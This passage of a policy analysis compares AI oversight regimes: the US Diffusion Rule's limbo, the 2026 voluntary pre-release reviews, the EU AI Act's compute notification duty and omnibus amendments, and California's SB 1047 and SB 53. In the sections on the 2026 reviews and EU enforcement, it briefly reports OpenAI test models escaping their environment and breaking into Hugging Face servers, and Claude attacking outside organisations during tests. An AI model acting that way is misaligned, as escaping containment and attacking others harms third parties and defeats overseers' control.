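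Commerce argued that it had only "initiated" a rescission and that telling its own staff what to enforce was an internal matter. GAO agreed that the rescission had only begun, which meant that the Diffusion Rule "remains legally in effect", but it rejected the claim that the non-enforcement policy was internal. Agencies may set priorities or postpone penalties, as the Department of Education did when it gave student borrowers a year's grace while their payments stayed due. But Commerce had set aside every duty in the rule for every company, with no end date. It had also told GAO that this would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which undercut its own argument. GAO concluded that the non-enforcement policy was a rule and that Commerce had to submit it to Congress.

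In one precedent, from January 2026, GAO decided that a federal regulator had made a rule when it announced in a press statement that certain credit unions no longer had to report their income from overdraft fees. On GAO's reasoning, an agency that drops even a light duty by press release is making a rule.

The decision did not restart enforcement. The law firm Pillsbury notes that BIS had not submitted the press release to Congress or indicated whether it would. The firm advises exporters to keep checking their transactions against the Diffusion Rule, because the government has five years to bring a case over a breach.

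Suppose an American company sent the weights of a closed model, trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and better than any open one, to a Brazilian company in June 2025 without a licence. BIS had not repealed the rule that May, so the transfer was a breach on paper. The government could act on it until June 2030, which is after the next presidential term starts in January 2029. The company could reply that it had relied on the government's announcement, and it might well win, but its lawyers can't promise that.

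The uncertainty also affects companies that liked parts of the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* said exporters could use the new licence exceptions as soon as BIS published the rule. GAO found that the non-enforcement policy had suspended these exceptions too, so an exporter who relies on one can't be sure that BIS will honour it.

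### The official reasons compared

The reporting duty and the export licence ended within four months of each other, under the same new administration. Official statements called both sets of rules burdensome. In January 2025 the White House objected to the "unnecessarily burdensome" requirements of Biden's AI order, and in May Commerce objected to the "burdensome new regulatory requirements" of the export rule. The complaint fits the export rule much better, because quotas and licences could cost American companies large sales.

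Commerce also argued that the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status", a reason that had no counterpart in January. That is an objection to how the rule sorted countries, mainly for chip sales. Neither set of statements contained any criticism of the 10^26 figure or of using compute to decide which models to cover. In both cases the compute threshold was a small part of a larger package, which the administration abandoned for reasons that had little to do with the threshold.

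Both statements also express hostility to the previous government. Kessler rejected "the Biden Administration's attempt to impose its own ill-conceived and counterproductive AI policies", and Trump's January order condemned Biden's practices in general. Biden's authorship of both measures may therefore explain both outcomes, but two cases with the same author and the same successor aren't enough to separate it from other causes.

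Which lasted longer depends on how you measure it. Companies answered the government's questions under the reporting duty for about a year, while the export licence never reached its compliance date. But the export rule was still law more than a year after Commerce announced its end, whereas the order behind the reporting duty was revoked in a day. The new administration may not have objected to licences in general, since its own 2026 draft would have required permits for AI chips worldwide.

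## The voluntary US model reviews of 2026

On 2 June 2026, a little over sixteen months after revoking Biden's AI order, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to voluntarily show the government their most capable models before releasing them. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models offline. Critics on both the left and the right now describe the reviews as de facto licensing.

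The change of course followed Anthropic's April announcement of Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company withheld it from the public. By early May, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models. A draft order that Gizmodo obtained would have let companies give the government access up to 90 days before wider release. Trump was due to sign it in front of technology executives but canceled the signing. The order he signed in June cut the period to 30 days.

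### What the order asks developers to do

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets a developer ask the government whether a model it is developing is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days, on terms that protect its trade secrets and limit who may see the model. The developer can also work with the government to choose "trusted partners", such as critical infrastructure companies, that get the model early so they can strengthen their defences.

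The 30 days end on the date when the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", although they are often described as a window before public release. If a developer planned to give its partners a model on 1 October and everyone else on 1 November, the government's access could begin on 1 September, two months before the public launch. The order doesn't limit how long partners can have the model before the public does.

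The Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the military's electronic intelligence agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), lead the reviews. They consult the president's science adviser, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy in the White House. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which ran the 2024 survey of AI developers, has no named role in the reviews.

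The order does not let any of these agencies block a release. A developer that skips the review, or whose model alarms the reviewers, can still launch without breaking any rule in the order. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But this clause covers only what the section authorizes, and another clause preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws, including Commerce's powers over exports.

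### How the government decides which models count

The order contains no compute threshold. It tells the agencies to develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold on it. The director of the NSA then uses the results to decide which models the order covers.

Designating models by their ability to break into computers addresses the main weakness of a compute trigger. A small model that is very good at this could qualify, while a huge one that is bad at it would not. The disadvantage is that officials can't designate a model before it is trained, which a compute threshold would let them do.

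Developers also can't easily check whether the order covers them. Anyone could compare a training run with Biden's published figure of 10^26 operations, but the NSA's threshold is secret, and the government shares its assessments only "as appropriate". The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors, while the government makes the final decision.

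The framework the agencies wrote that summer seems to have made the definition vaguer. People briefed on White House meetings told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state of the art" (*Scoop*, 2026). In September another source described the definition to Axios as the government telling companies that they know when they are making a new frontier model, "you know what I mean". The classified benchmark may be more exact, but companies were still unsure how to apply the definition a month after the agencies finished the framework.

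Open-weight models are exempt, although Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies in August they were considering including them. The reporting duty under Biden had no such exemption.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but declined to publish it. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and observers had expected to see the details. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Only participating companies would get the details, according to Axios (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

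Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) argues that the government now applies a "secret de facto regulatory regime", with no known legal authority, to models that come out every few weeks or months. The government produced 132 pages in September. The AI critic Gary Marcus wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that these pages revealed the framework only "very partly".

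On 30 October the National Cyber Director's office told Protect Democracy that it was withholding the remaining 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the list that the government had to provide. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government claims, among other things, that releasing it could gravely damage national security, which is hard to reconcile with the official's August remark implying it was unclassified. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's claims.

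Of the 30 records on the list, 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a covered model before its release. They are dated from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were clearing partners before the framework existed and continued afterwards. The government chose the partners from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director. Taking part therefore seems to involve a company telling the government who its customers are, which the order does not mention.

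### The argument that this is licensing

The strongest evidence that the reviews are not really voluntary is a directive BIS issued to Anthropic on 12 June. BIS gave the company ninety minutes to comply, and Anthropic suspended access worldwide to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Protect Democracy, the government had never before used this export authority to control access to an AI model. The directive also went further than the AI Diffusion Rule, which had not restricted access over the internet. At first only government-designated partners regained access to Mythos 5. BIS lifted all the controls on 30 June.

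In the meantime, OpenAI had agreed, at the government's request, to release its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners instead of to everyone as planned. The company said it did not want such arrangements to become permanent, according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026). The administration allowed a broad launch about two weeks later.

The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, concedes that no single step amounts to licensing but argues that together they do. OpenAI had just seen the government take a competitor's products off the market, so it had good reason to agree to a request it could legally refuse. Some on the right agree. A post from the Foundation for American Innovation, *What Should Be Done* (2026), calls the programme a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Fortune (2026) reported that Adam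 Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expected it to be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach.

Others put more weight on the law. An article in Just Security points out that the order cites no statute that could support licensing, so the courts would quickly stop any attempt to require permits. This is probably right about formal permits, but informal pressure is harder to challenge because a company that agrees to a request has no order to contest in court. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reads section 3(c) as ruling out an AI equivalent of drug approval. It adds that the benchmark would still be a firmer basis for compulsory reviews than Biden's order was.

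The administration's main answer to critics is that the order makes participation voluntary and disclaims any licensing power. It has defended the secrecy by arguing that national security tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar. Starks (2026) reported in *National cyber director* that in October the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, was still warning against overregulating AI and calling for closer work with industry. None of this explains what would happen to a company that refused, which is the critics' central question.

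The June episodes show that the government was willing to restrict releases and that companies complied. They are weaker evidence about the framework, because both restrictions ended before the agencies finished it. "De facto licensing" describes June fairly well. Whether it also describes the reviews since August depends on how freely developers can decline them, and there has been no clear public test of that. A source in Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". That could mean anything from ordinary lobbying to fear of another directive.

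### The 2023 duty and the 2026 reviews compared

| | Reporting duty of 2023 | Reviews of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsion | Compulsory | Voluntary on paper, with some evidence of pressure |
| Trigger | A published compute threshold, mainly 10^26 operations | The NSA's designation, based on a classified cyber benchmark |
| Content | Written answers about training, security and test results | Access to the model itself, and customer lists for choosing partners |
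| Confidentiality | Secret answers, public rules | Secret reviews under unpublished rules |
| Legal basis | The Defense Production Act | No specific statute |

Biden's order and the 2026 reviews overlap most in what they reveal about a model's dangerous abilities. Under the order, developers described the results of their own tests. The reviews provide better evidence because officials can test the model themselves. The Congressional Research Service expects that participants may also face probing questions about a model's design, training data and red-team results, so the overlap may be larger in practice.

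The 2026 order does not cover training plans or the location of large computing clusters, the information that made Biden's 2023 reporting duty useful as an early warning. A review before release can also come too late. In July 2026, OpenAI models that were still in internal testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The 2023 duty would not have prevented this either, but it covered models from the planning stage.

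The legal basis for the reviews differs from that for Biden's orders only if the reviews are voluntary. A government needs no statutory power to accept help that companies offer freely, but it does need that power if its requests are really orders. Protect Democracy asked for records showing the legal authority for the reviews. The government identified one document, a draft executive order from May that includes discussion with Justice Department lawyers, and withheld it.

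The legal basis for some of the secrecy is also uncertain. The government relies partly on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to justify withholding the framework. That law's protections for companies that share information lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, and by September 2026 Congress had twice extended them temporarily. The Defense Production Act, by contrast, contains both the power to demand the reports and a confidentiality rule.

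The reviews look more like a different policy than a continuation of the old duty. The government still wants to know what the most capable models can do before they spread, but it has changed who must take part, which models count and what it learns about them. A closer precedent is the earlier agreements that gave NIST access to new Anthropic and OpenAI models before and after release. Those were also voluntary and did not require the results to be public. The 2026 order therefore should not count as an extension of the reporting duty's life, although it serves part of the same purpose.

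The reviews also cast doubt on the idea that the reporting duty ended because it was burdensome. The administration complained of burdensome requirements in January 2025, but it later took two commercial products offline at ninety minutes' notice. It seems to have changed its mind because of a model with alarming abilities, which did not exist when it revoked Biden's order.

The new arrangement could end as easily as the old one, because it also depends on an executive order. The administration could stop the reviews or make them stricter without revoking the order. As long as the framework stays secret, only the participating companies would be certain to learn of either change.

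## The EU duty to notify the Commission of large models

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must tell the European Commission when it trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 FLOP. The duty began to apply on 2 August 2025, about six months after Trump revoked its American counterpart. It is harder to repeal than an executive order, because repeal would take a vote of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Those two bodies amended the Act in 2026, under heavy pressure to simplify it, but left this duty unchanged.

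### Which models the duty covers

Article 51 of the Act creates a class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" for the most capable general models, whose failure or misuse could cause harm across the EU. According to *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, a briefing by the law firm Steptoe, a model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities.

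The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must consider criteria listed in an annex to the Act, including the model's size, benchmark results and number of users. This power partly answers the complaint that compute thresholds miss small but capable models. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP falls below the threshold for the presumption, but the Commission can still designate it if it performs like a larger one.

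The threshold is a tenth of the American one. The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that training a model at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros and that only a handful of companies made such models. Heim and Koessler's figure of $7 million is lower, partly because it covers only chip time.

The EU duty is harder to abolish than Biden's was, but not much harder to narrow, because the Commission can change the threshold through a "delegated act". This is a piece of secondary legislation that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Either body can extend that period by another three months, and either can revoke the Commission's power to change the threshold. The Commission could therefore raise the threshold to 10^26 without a vote of approval from either body. Developers whose largest models fall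 between the old and new thresholds would then be free of the presumption, and so of the duty to notify, without any repeal of Article 52.

### The two-week deadline

According to *Article 52* on the European Commission's AI Act help desk, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met". The notice must include the information needed to show that the model qualifies, usually an estimate of its training compute.

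The notification deadline can pass long before training ends. Developers set aside computing resources in advance, according to Recital 112 of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

Suppose a company plans a dense model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens. The usual formula gives 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company settles on this plan and reserves the chips on 1 March, its notice is due by 15 March, even if training runs until August.

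The start of the two weeks is less obvious when plans change. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP, so its developer does not have to notify the Commission. If the developer decides in June to add 2 × 10^24 FLOP of training, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^25 and the two weeks run from that decision. Because the Commission accepts estimates that are off by up to 30 per cent, a cautious developer might have notified it from the start.

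The notice duty alone is lighter than either version of the American duty, because Article 52 requires only one notice per model and no answers about security or safety tests.

### Contesting the classification

A developer can argue in its notice that the model should not be classed as posing systemic risk. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded Issue 8* (2024) explains that this requires "sufficiently substantiated arguments" based on the model's specific characteristics. The developer might show that a large model did badly on the usual benchmarks or is good at little besides translation. The developer bears the burden of proof. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to answer and does not suspend the developer's other duties in the meantime.

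If the Commission has designated a model on its own initiative, the developer can ask it to reconsider, but only after six months and only with new evidence. If the Commission designated a model on 1 March, the developer could first ask on 1 September. If the Commission then confirmed its decision on 1 December, the developer could not ask again until the following June.

A developer can't avoid classification by failing to notify the Commission, because classification depends on the model and doesn't require a notice. If the Commission learns of a large model that no one has reported, it can designate the model on its own initiative.

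### What a notification leads to

Every developer of a general-purpose model has some duties under Article 53, such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds four more for models in the systemic-risk class. Developers must:

- test the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial tests in which people try to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks
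- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, without undue delay
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattacks.

The duty to mitigate risks is the heaviest of these, and it makes the Act's duties much heavier than the American order's. The Act is still less strict than a licensing requirement, because the developer can release the model without waiting for approval.

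The EU's notification duty is therefore not a reporting-only trigger, although it looks like one when read alone. The heavier duties attached to it give developers more reason to stay below the threshold. A company planning a run of 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP could use a tenth less training data and finish at about 9.5 × 10^24. It would then avoid the EU's testing and risk management requirements as well as the paperwork, unless the Commission designated the model anyway.

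The link also makes the notification duty a poor test of whether light duties last. The Commission needs the notices to identify which models Article 55 covers, so anyone who wants to keep the heavy duties has a reason to defend the light one. Biden's reporting duty, by contrast, had no heavier duty attached.

### Notifications and the public list

It is unclear how many notices the Commission has received. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 publicly announced models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, but the number of notices could be quite different. Developers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 comply with the Act, so some of those models may not have needed a notice yet. The Commission may also have received notices about training runs that are not publicly known.

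The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models in the class and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Act sets no deadline for the first version, and it is unclear whether the Commission has published a list.

The best public sign of which companies consider themselves covered is who signed the safety chapter of the code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. That chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and describes how a developer can comply with Article 55. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI signed it, while Meta refused to sign any of the code. But a signature covers the company in general and doesn't identify particular models.

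The list matters for how long the duty lasts, because outsiders can't use a confidential notice. With a published list, journalists and researchers could check, for instance, whether a model widely known to be very large is missing.

### The pressure to simplify

The Act came under pressure from several directions, including from the Commission itself. The Commission had made competitiveness its main economic theme after a 2024 report by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, which blamed complicated regulation for part of Europe's weak growth. In January 2025 it promised to cut companies' administrative burdens by at least 25 per cent, and by 35 per cent for small and medium-sized companies. Because those burdens consist largely of forms, filings and reports, the target could put a reporting duty at risk even if complying with it costs companies little.

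The American government objected too. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance warned at an AI summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. In August Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he believed discriminated against American companies.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, made the most specific request, asking the Commission to pause the Act for two years. They wanted the pause to cover the duties on general-purpose models, due to start the following month, and those on high-risk systems. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause and no grace period.

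Four months later, on 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed delays after all, as part of a package of amendments to the Act called the AI omnibus. The delays would mainly affect the high-risk duties and, for existing systems, the duty to mark AI-generated content. The proposal did not delay the duties on general-purpose models.

### The omnibus from proposal to law

The Act regulates high-risk systems separately from general-purpose models and classifies them by their use, regardless of compute. They are either used in sensitive areas such as hiring, education and credit scoring, or serve as safety components in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act places heavy duties on the very large number of companies that develop these systems. They must manage risks, control the quality of training data, allow for human oversight and show that a system complies before they sell it.

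The Commission originally proposed that the duties start once it had confirmed that technical standards were ready, and by a final date at the latest. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates. The table compares the main changes in the proposal with those in the adopted law.

| Rule | Proposed in November 2025 | Adopted in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties | Start when standards are ready, by December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest | Start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for products |
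| Registering systems that developers consider exempt from high-risk status | Abolished | Kept in a shorter form |
| Training staff to understand AI | Governments encourage companies to do it | Companies keep a weaker duty |
| Marking AI-generated content | Existing systems have until February 2027 | Existing systems have until 2 December 2026 |
| AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, or child abuse material | No new ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |

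Parliament adopted its first set of amendments on 26 March 2026. Negotiators had expected a deal in late April, but according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, they were still arguing about which regulated products the Act should cover. They settled this partly by moving machinery from the Act's main high-risk regime to its own product-safety law. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records its final vote on 16 June, and the Council agreed on 29 June. The law came into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have started.

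The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the delay to the lateness of both the standards that were supposed to tell companies how to comply and the national authorities that would supervise them. This is a reasonable justification, since a company can't easily prove that it meets a standard nobody has written. But the competitiveness campaign probably mattered as well, because the recitals also describe the compliance burden as "heavier than expected".

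The omnibus postponed the heavier duties before they started, by 16 months for sensitive uses and 12 months for products. It left the content of most of them intact, whereas Colorado's legislators first delayed their state's heavier AI law and then replaced it. The omnibus also weakened a much lighter duty that was already in force. Since February 2025, companies had had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They now have to take measures to "support the development" of that understanding, and the law specifies that they need not guarantee any particular level. The online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* is therefore slightly too generous in saying that the omnibus rolled back nothing already in force.

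### What happened to Articles 51 to 55

The omnibus barely touched the rules for general-purpose models:

| Article | Subject | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | The systemic-risk class and the 10^25 presumption | None |
| 52 | Notification, objections, designation and the public list | None |
| 53 | Documentation and other duties for all general-purpose models | None |
| 54 | Representatives in the EU for foreign developers | None |
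| 55 | Testing, mitigating risks, reporting incidents and security | None |
| 56 | Codes of practice | The Commission can no longer give a code general validity across the EU, and must publish its view of whether the code is adequate |

Nobody with a formal role in the negotiations seems to have tried to change Articles 51 to 55. The European Parliament and Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a negotiating document of 8 May, lists the positions of the Commission, Parliament and the Council alongside the draft agreement, and it goes straight from Article 50 to Article 56.

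Parliament tried to require developers of general-purpose models to cooperate closely with companies that build high-risk systems on top of their models, by supplying documentation and access for testing. The draft agreement dropped this duty. However, the final law requires a company supplying an AI model for a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the system's developer, covering the information and technical access the developer needs.

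Article 52's duty to notify the Commission and Article 55's duty to mitigate systemic risks came through the same negotiations unchanged, so the lighter burden of notification can't explain why Article 52 survived. Neither duty was certain to survive, since the companies that wrote to the Commission in July 2025 had asked for a pause in both.

Timing is a more convincing explanation. The duties for general-purpose models had applied for more than three months when the Commission made its proposal, and the large developers had already prepared to comply. Postponing a duty is easier before it takes effect. Developers of these models also had a finished code of practice to follow, so the argument about missing standards didn't apply to them. The small number of companies covered probably helped too. A manufacturer of lifts or medical devices in almost any member state could complain to its government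 about the high-risk rules, but very few European companies train models above 10^25 FLOP.

### The dispute over registration

The omnibus contains a better test of whether light duties are more likely to survive. Some systems used in sensitive areas are exempt from high-risk status because they don't pose a significant risk. These might include a hiring tool that only converts CVs into a standard format and leaves all judgements to a recruiter. Developers decide for themselves whether the exemption applies, but those that claim it must document their reasoning under Article 6 and register the system in an EU database under Article 49.

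This is one of the lightest duties in the Act. A developer has to fill in a form with nine items, such as its name, the purpose of the system and the exemption it relies on. It doesn't have to test anything, change the product or wait for a reply.

The Commission proposed to abolish this light registration duty but only to delay the heavy duties on high-risk systems. It argued that the systems that had to be registered posed little risk, so even a small burden was disproportionate. Developers would no longer have had to register, but they would still have had to document their reasoning and show it to national authorities on request.

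The weakness in the Commission's argument is that the register exists to check whether these systems pose little risk. A developer that wrongly claims the exemption escapes all the high-risk duties, and without a register, an authority would not know which developers to ask for their reasoning. In a joint opinion of January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities advised against the change on similar grounds, warning that it would reduce accountability and give developers an incentive to claim the exemption too readily.

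Parliament rejected the abolition in its negotiating position, and the draft agreement had dropped it by 8 May. The final law keeps the duty, and its recitals call registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

Parliament and the Council removed two of the form's nine items. One was the list of member states where the system is available, which is a minor loss. The other was a short summary of the developer's grounds for considering the system exempt. The register will still show the CV tool maker's claim that the tool performs only a "narrow procedural task", but journalists and researchers won't see the reasons for it. National authorities can ask for the full reasoning.

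Under the definitions used for the other laws, lawmakers weakened this duty but did not repeal it. The Commission targeted it despite its light burden, because it was trying to cut forms and saw little value in this one. The duty survived because its defenders could point to a specific use for the information. This fits Fung and colleagues' account of disclosure better than the idea that nobody bothers to attack a light duty. The light burden may still have helped at the end of the negotiations, since shortening a form is an easy compromise. The register has yet to prove useful, because the rules that determine which of these systems are high-risk don't start until December 2027.

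### Enforcement since August 2026

The omnibus also kept 2 August 2026 as the date on which the Commission could begin enforcing the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, compared with New York's maximum of $1 million for a first violation.

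The omnibus was presented as simplification, but it strengthened enforcement for some products, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes. It gave the Commission more power over the largest AI developers. The Commission's AI Office now supervises most AI systems that run on a model from the same company, such as a chatbot made by the model's developer. The office can inspect the company's premises, seal its records and impose daily penalties until the company cooperates.

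The first enforcement test came quickly, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 and Anthropic later disclosed that Claude had attacked three outside organisations during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the AI Office had sent both companies requests for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reported that the office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

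These subjects fall under Article 55. There is no sign that either company failed to notify the Commission of a model, and officials would have learned very little from an Article 52 notice about how the companies contained their tests. The Commission is using the heavier duties, and notification is only the first step towards those.

Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

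Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that the Act's coverage of these incidents is disputed. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market (Osborne Clarke, *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission*, 2026), and both incidents happened during tests. The exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as deliberate testing outside a laboratory or simulated environment, which doesn't describe a model escaping from a simulation well.

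The Commission has some good replies. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. According to the Act's recitals, developers should manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, and the notification deadline can fall before training ends, so legislators clearly intended some duties to apply before release. The exclusion is also weaker for any model already on the EU market when the tests took place.

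The companies could answer that Article 52 refers explicitly to models that have yet to cross the threshold, while Article 55 contains no such wording. If a court accepted this argument, developers would have to tell the Commission about a large model during training but would not have to mitigate the model's risks until release. The EU would then have something close to a reporting-only trigger for the period before release.

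## California: from a vetoed safety bill to a transparency law

State senator Scott Wiener wrote two California bills for developers of very large AI models, both with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the heavier one, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the lighter one, SB 53, exactly a year later. Because the author, governor and compute threshold were the same, the two bills come closer to a controlled comparison than anything at the federal or EU level. But SB 53 has applied only since January 2026, so the comparison mainly shows which duties can become law rather than how long they last.

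### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost $70 million. At that price, $100 million would buy about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the cost limit would probably have determined which models were covered. If the price of computation halved, $100 million would buy nearly 3 × 10^26 operations. The bill also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million.

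The duties started before training. A developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control, but not copies that other people had downloaded. The developer also had to write and follow a safety protocol, and publish it with any sensitive parts removed. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test the model and when it would shut the model down.

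Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm" and take reasonable care to prevent it. Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. The bill prohibited release if there was an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. These duties were substantive but didn't amount to a licensing requirement, because the developer judged the risk itself without needing official approval.

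"Reasonable care" is a standard from negligence law, and a court would have had to decide what it meant for AI. The bill listed factors to consider, such as whether the developer had followed its protocol, how carefully it had investigated the risks, and how its protocol compared with those of competitors. A developer could therefore have fully followed its own protocol and still lost in court because the protocol was too weak.

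From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year. The auditor could have seen unredacted documents and identified failures, but could not have stopped a release. Each developer would have had to publish a version of the auditor's report, have a senior executive sign a yearly statement of compliance, and report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.

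A first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could bring a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training computation, and later violations up to 30 per cent. For a model whose training computation cost $100 million, the maximum penalties were $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also seek court orders and damages.

The bill would also have applied to owners of computing clusters above the capacity threshold in Biden's order, 10^20 operations per second. They would have had to identify customers who bought enough computation to train a covered model, and be able to shut down those customers' machines.

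### The veto and "trust but verify"

In his veto message, Newsom objected to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill didn't take into account how people used a model. It would apply strict standards to a large model used for trivial tasks, but not to a small one used for important decisions with sensitive data.

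The objection about small models is often made against compute thresholds, and it applies equally to SB 53, which Newsom signed. The final version of SB 53 arguably relies on compute even more, because legislators removed an earlier provision that covered models below the threshold. The complaint about trivial uses is serious if crossing the threshold means a developer must show that it took reasonable care against catastrophe, but much less serious if the developer must publish a report. Newsom seems to have disliked the combination of a crude threshold and heavy duties more than the threshold itself, which is close to Heim and Koessler's argument.

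In the message, Newsom still supported regulation. According to the California State Assembly analysis of SB 53, he wanted "clear and enforceable" consequences for bad actors, but also rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. The latter phrase presumably means evidence about where the technology is heading. Newsom then convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, to provide that evidence.

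The group published its final report in June 2025. Bommasani and colleagues summed up their principles as "trust but verify". AI companies know far more about their models than any state agency does, so the state lets them design their own safety measures. In return, the companies must disclose what they do, and others must be able to check those disclosures through means such as outside evaluations, incident reports and protection for employees who report problems. According to *California’s SB 53*, an explainer by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, the report emphasized whistleblower protection and consistency with leading safety practices.

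Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025, before the report came out, and the bill became the vehicle for its recommendations.

### What SB 53 requires, and of whom

SB 53 has two tiers of developers. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The table follows the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws.

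| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
|---|---|---|
| Report with each new model | Publish the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions, and contact details | Add summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Safety framework | No duty | Write, publish and follow one, and review it every year |
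| Risks from using models internally | No duty | Send the state summaries of any assessments, normally every three months |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Same |
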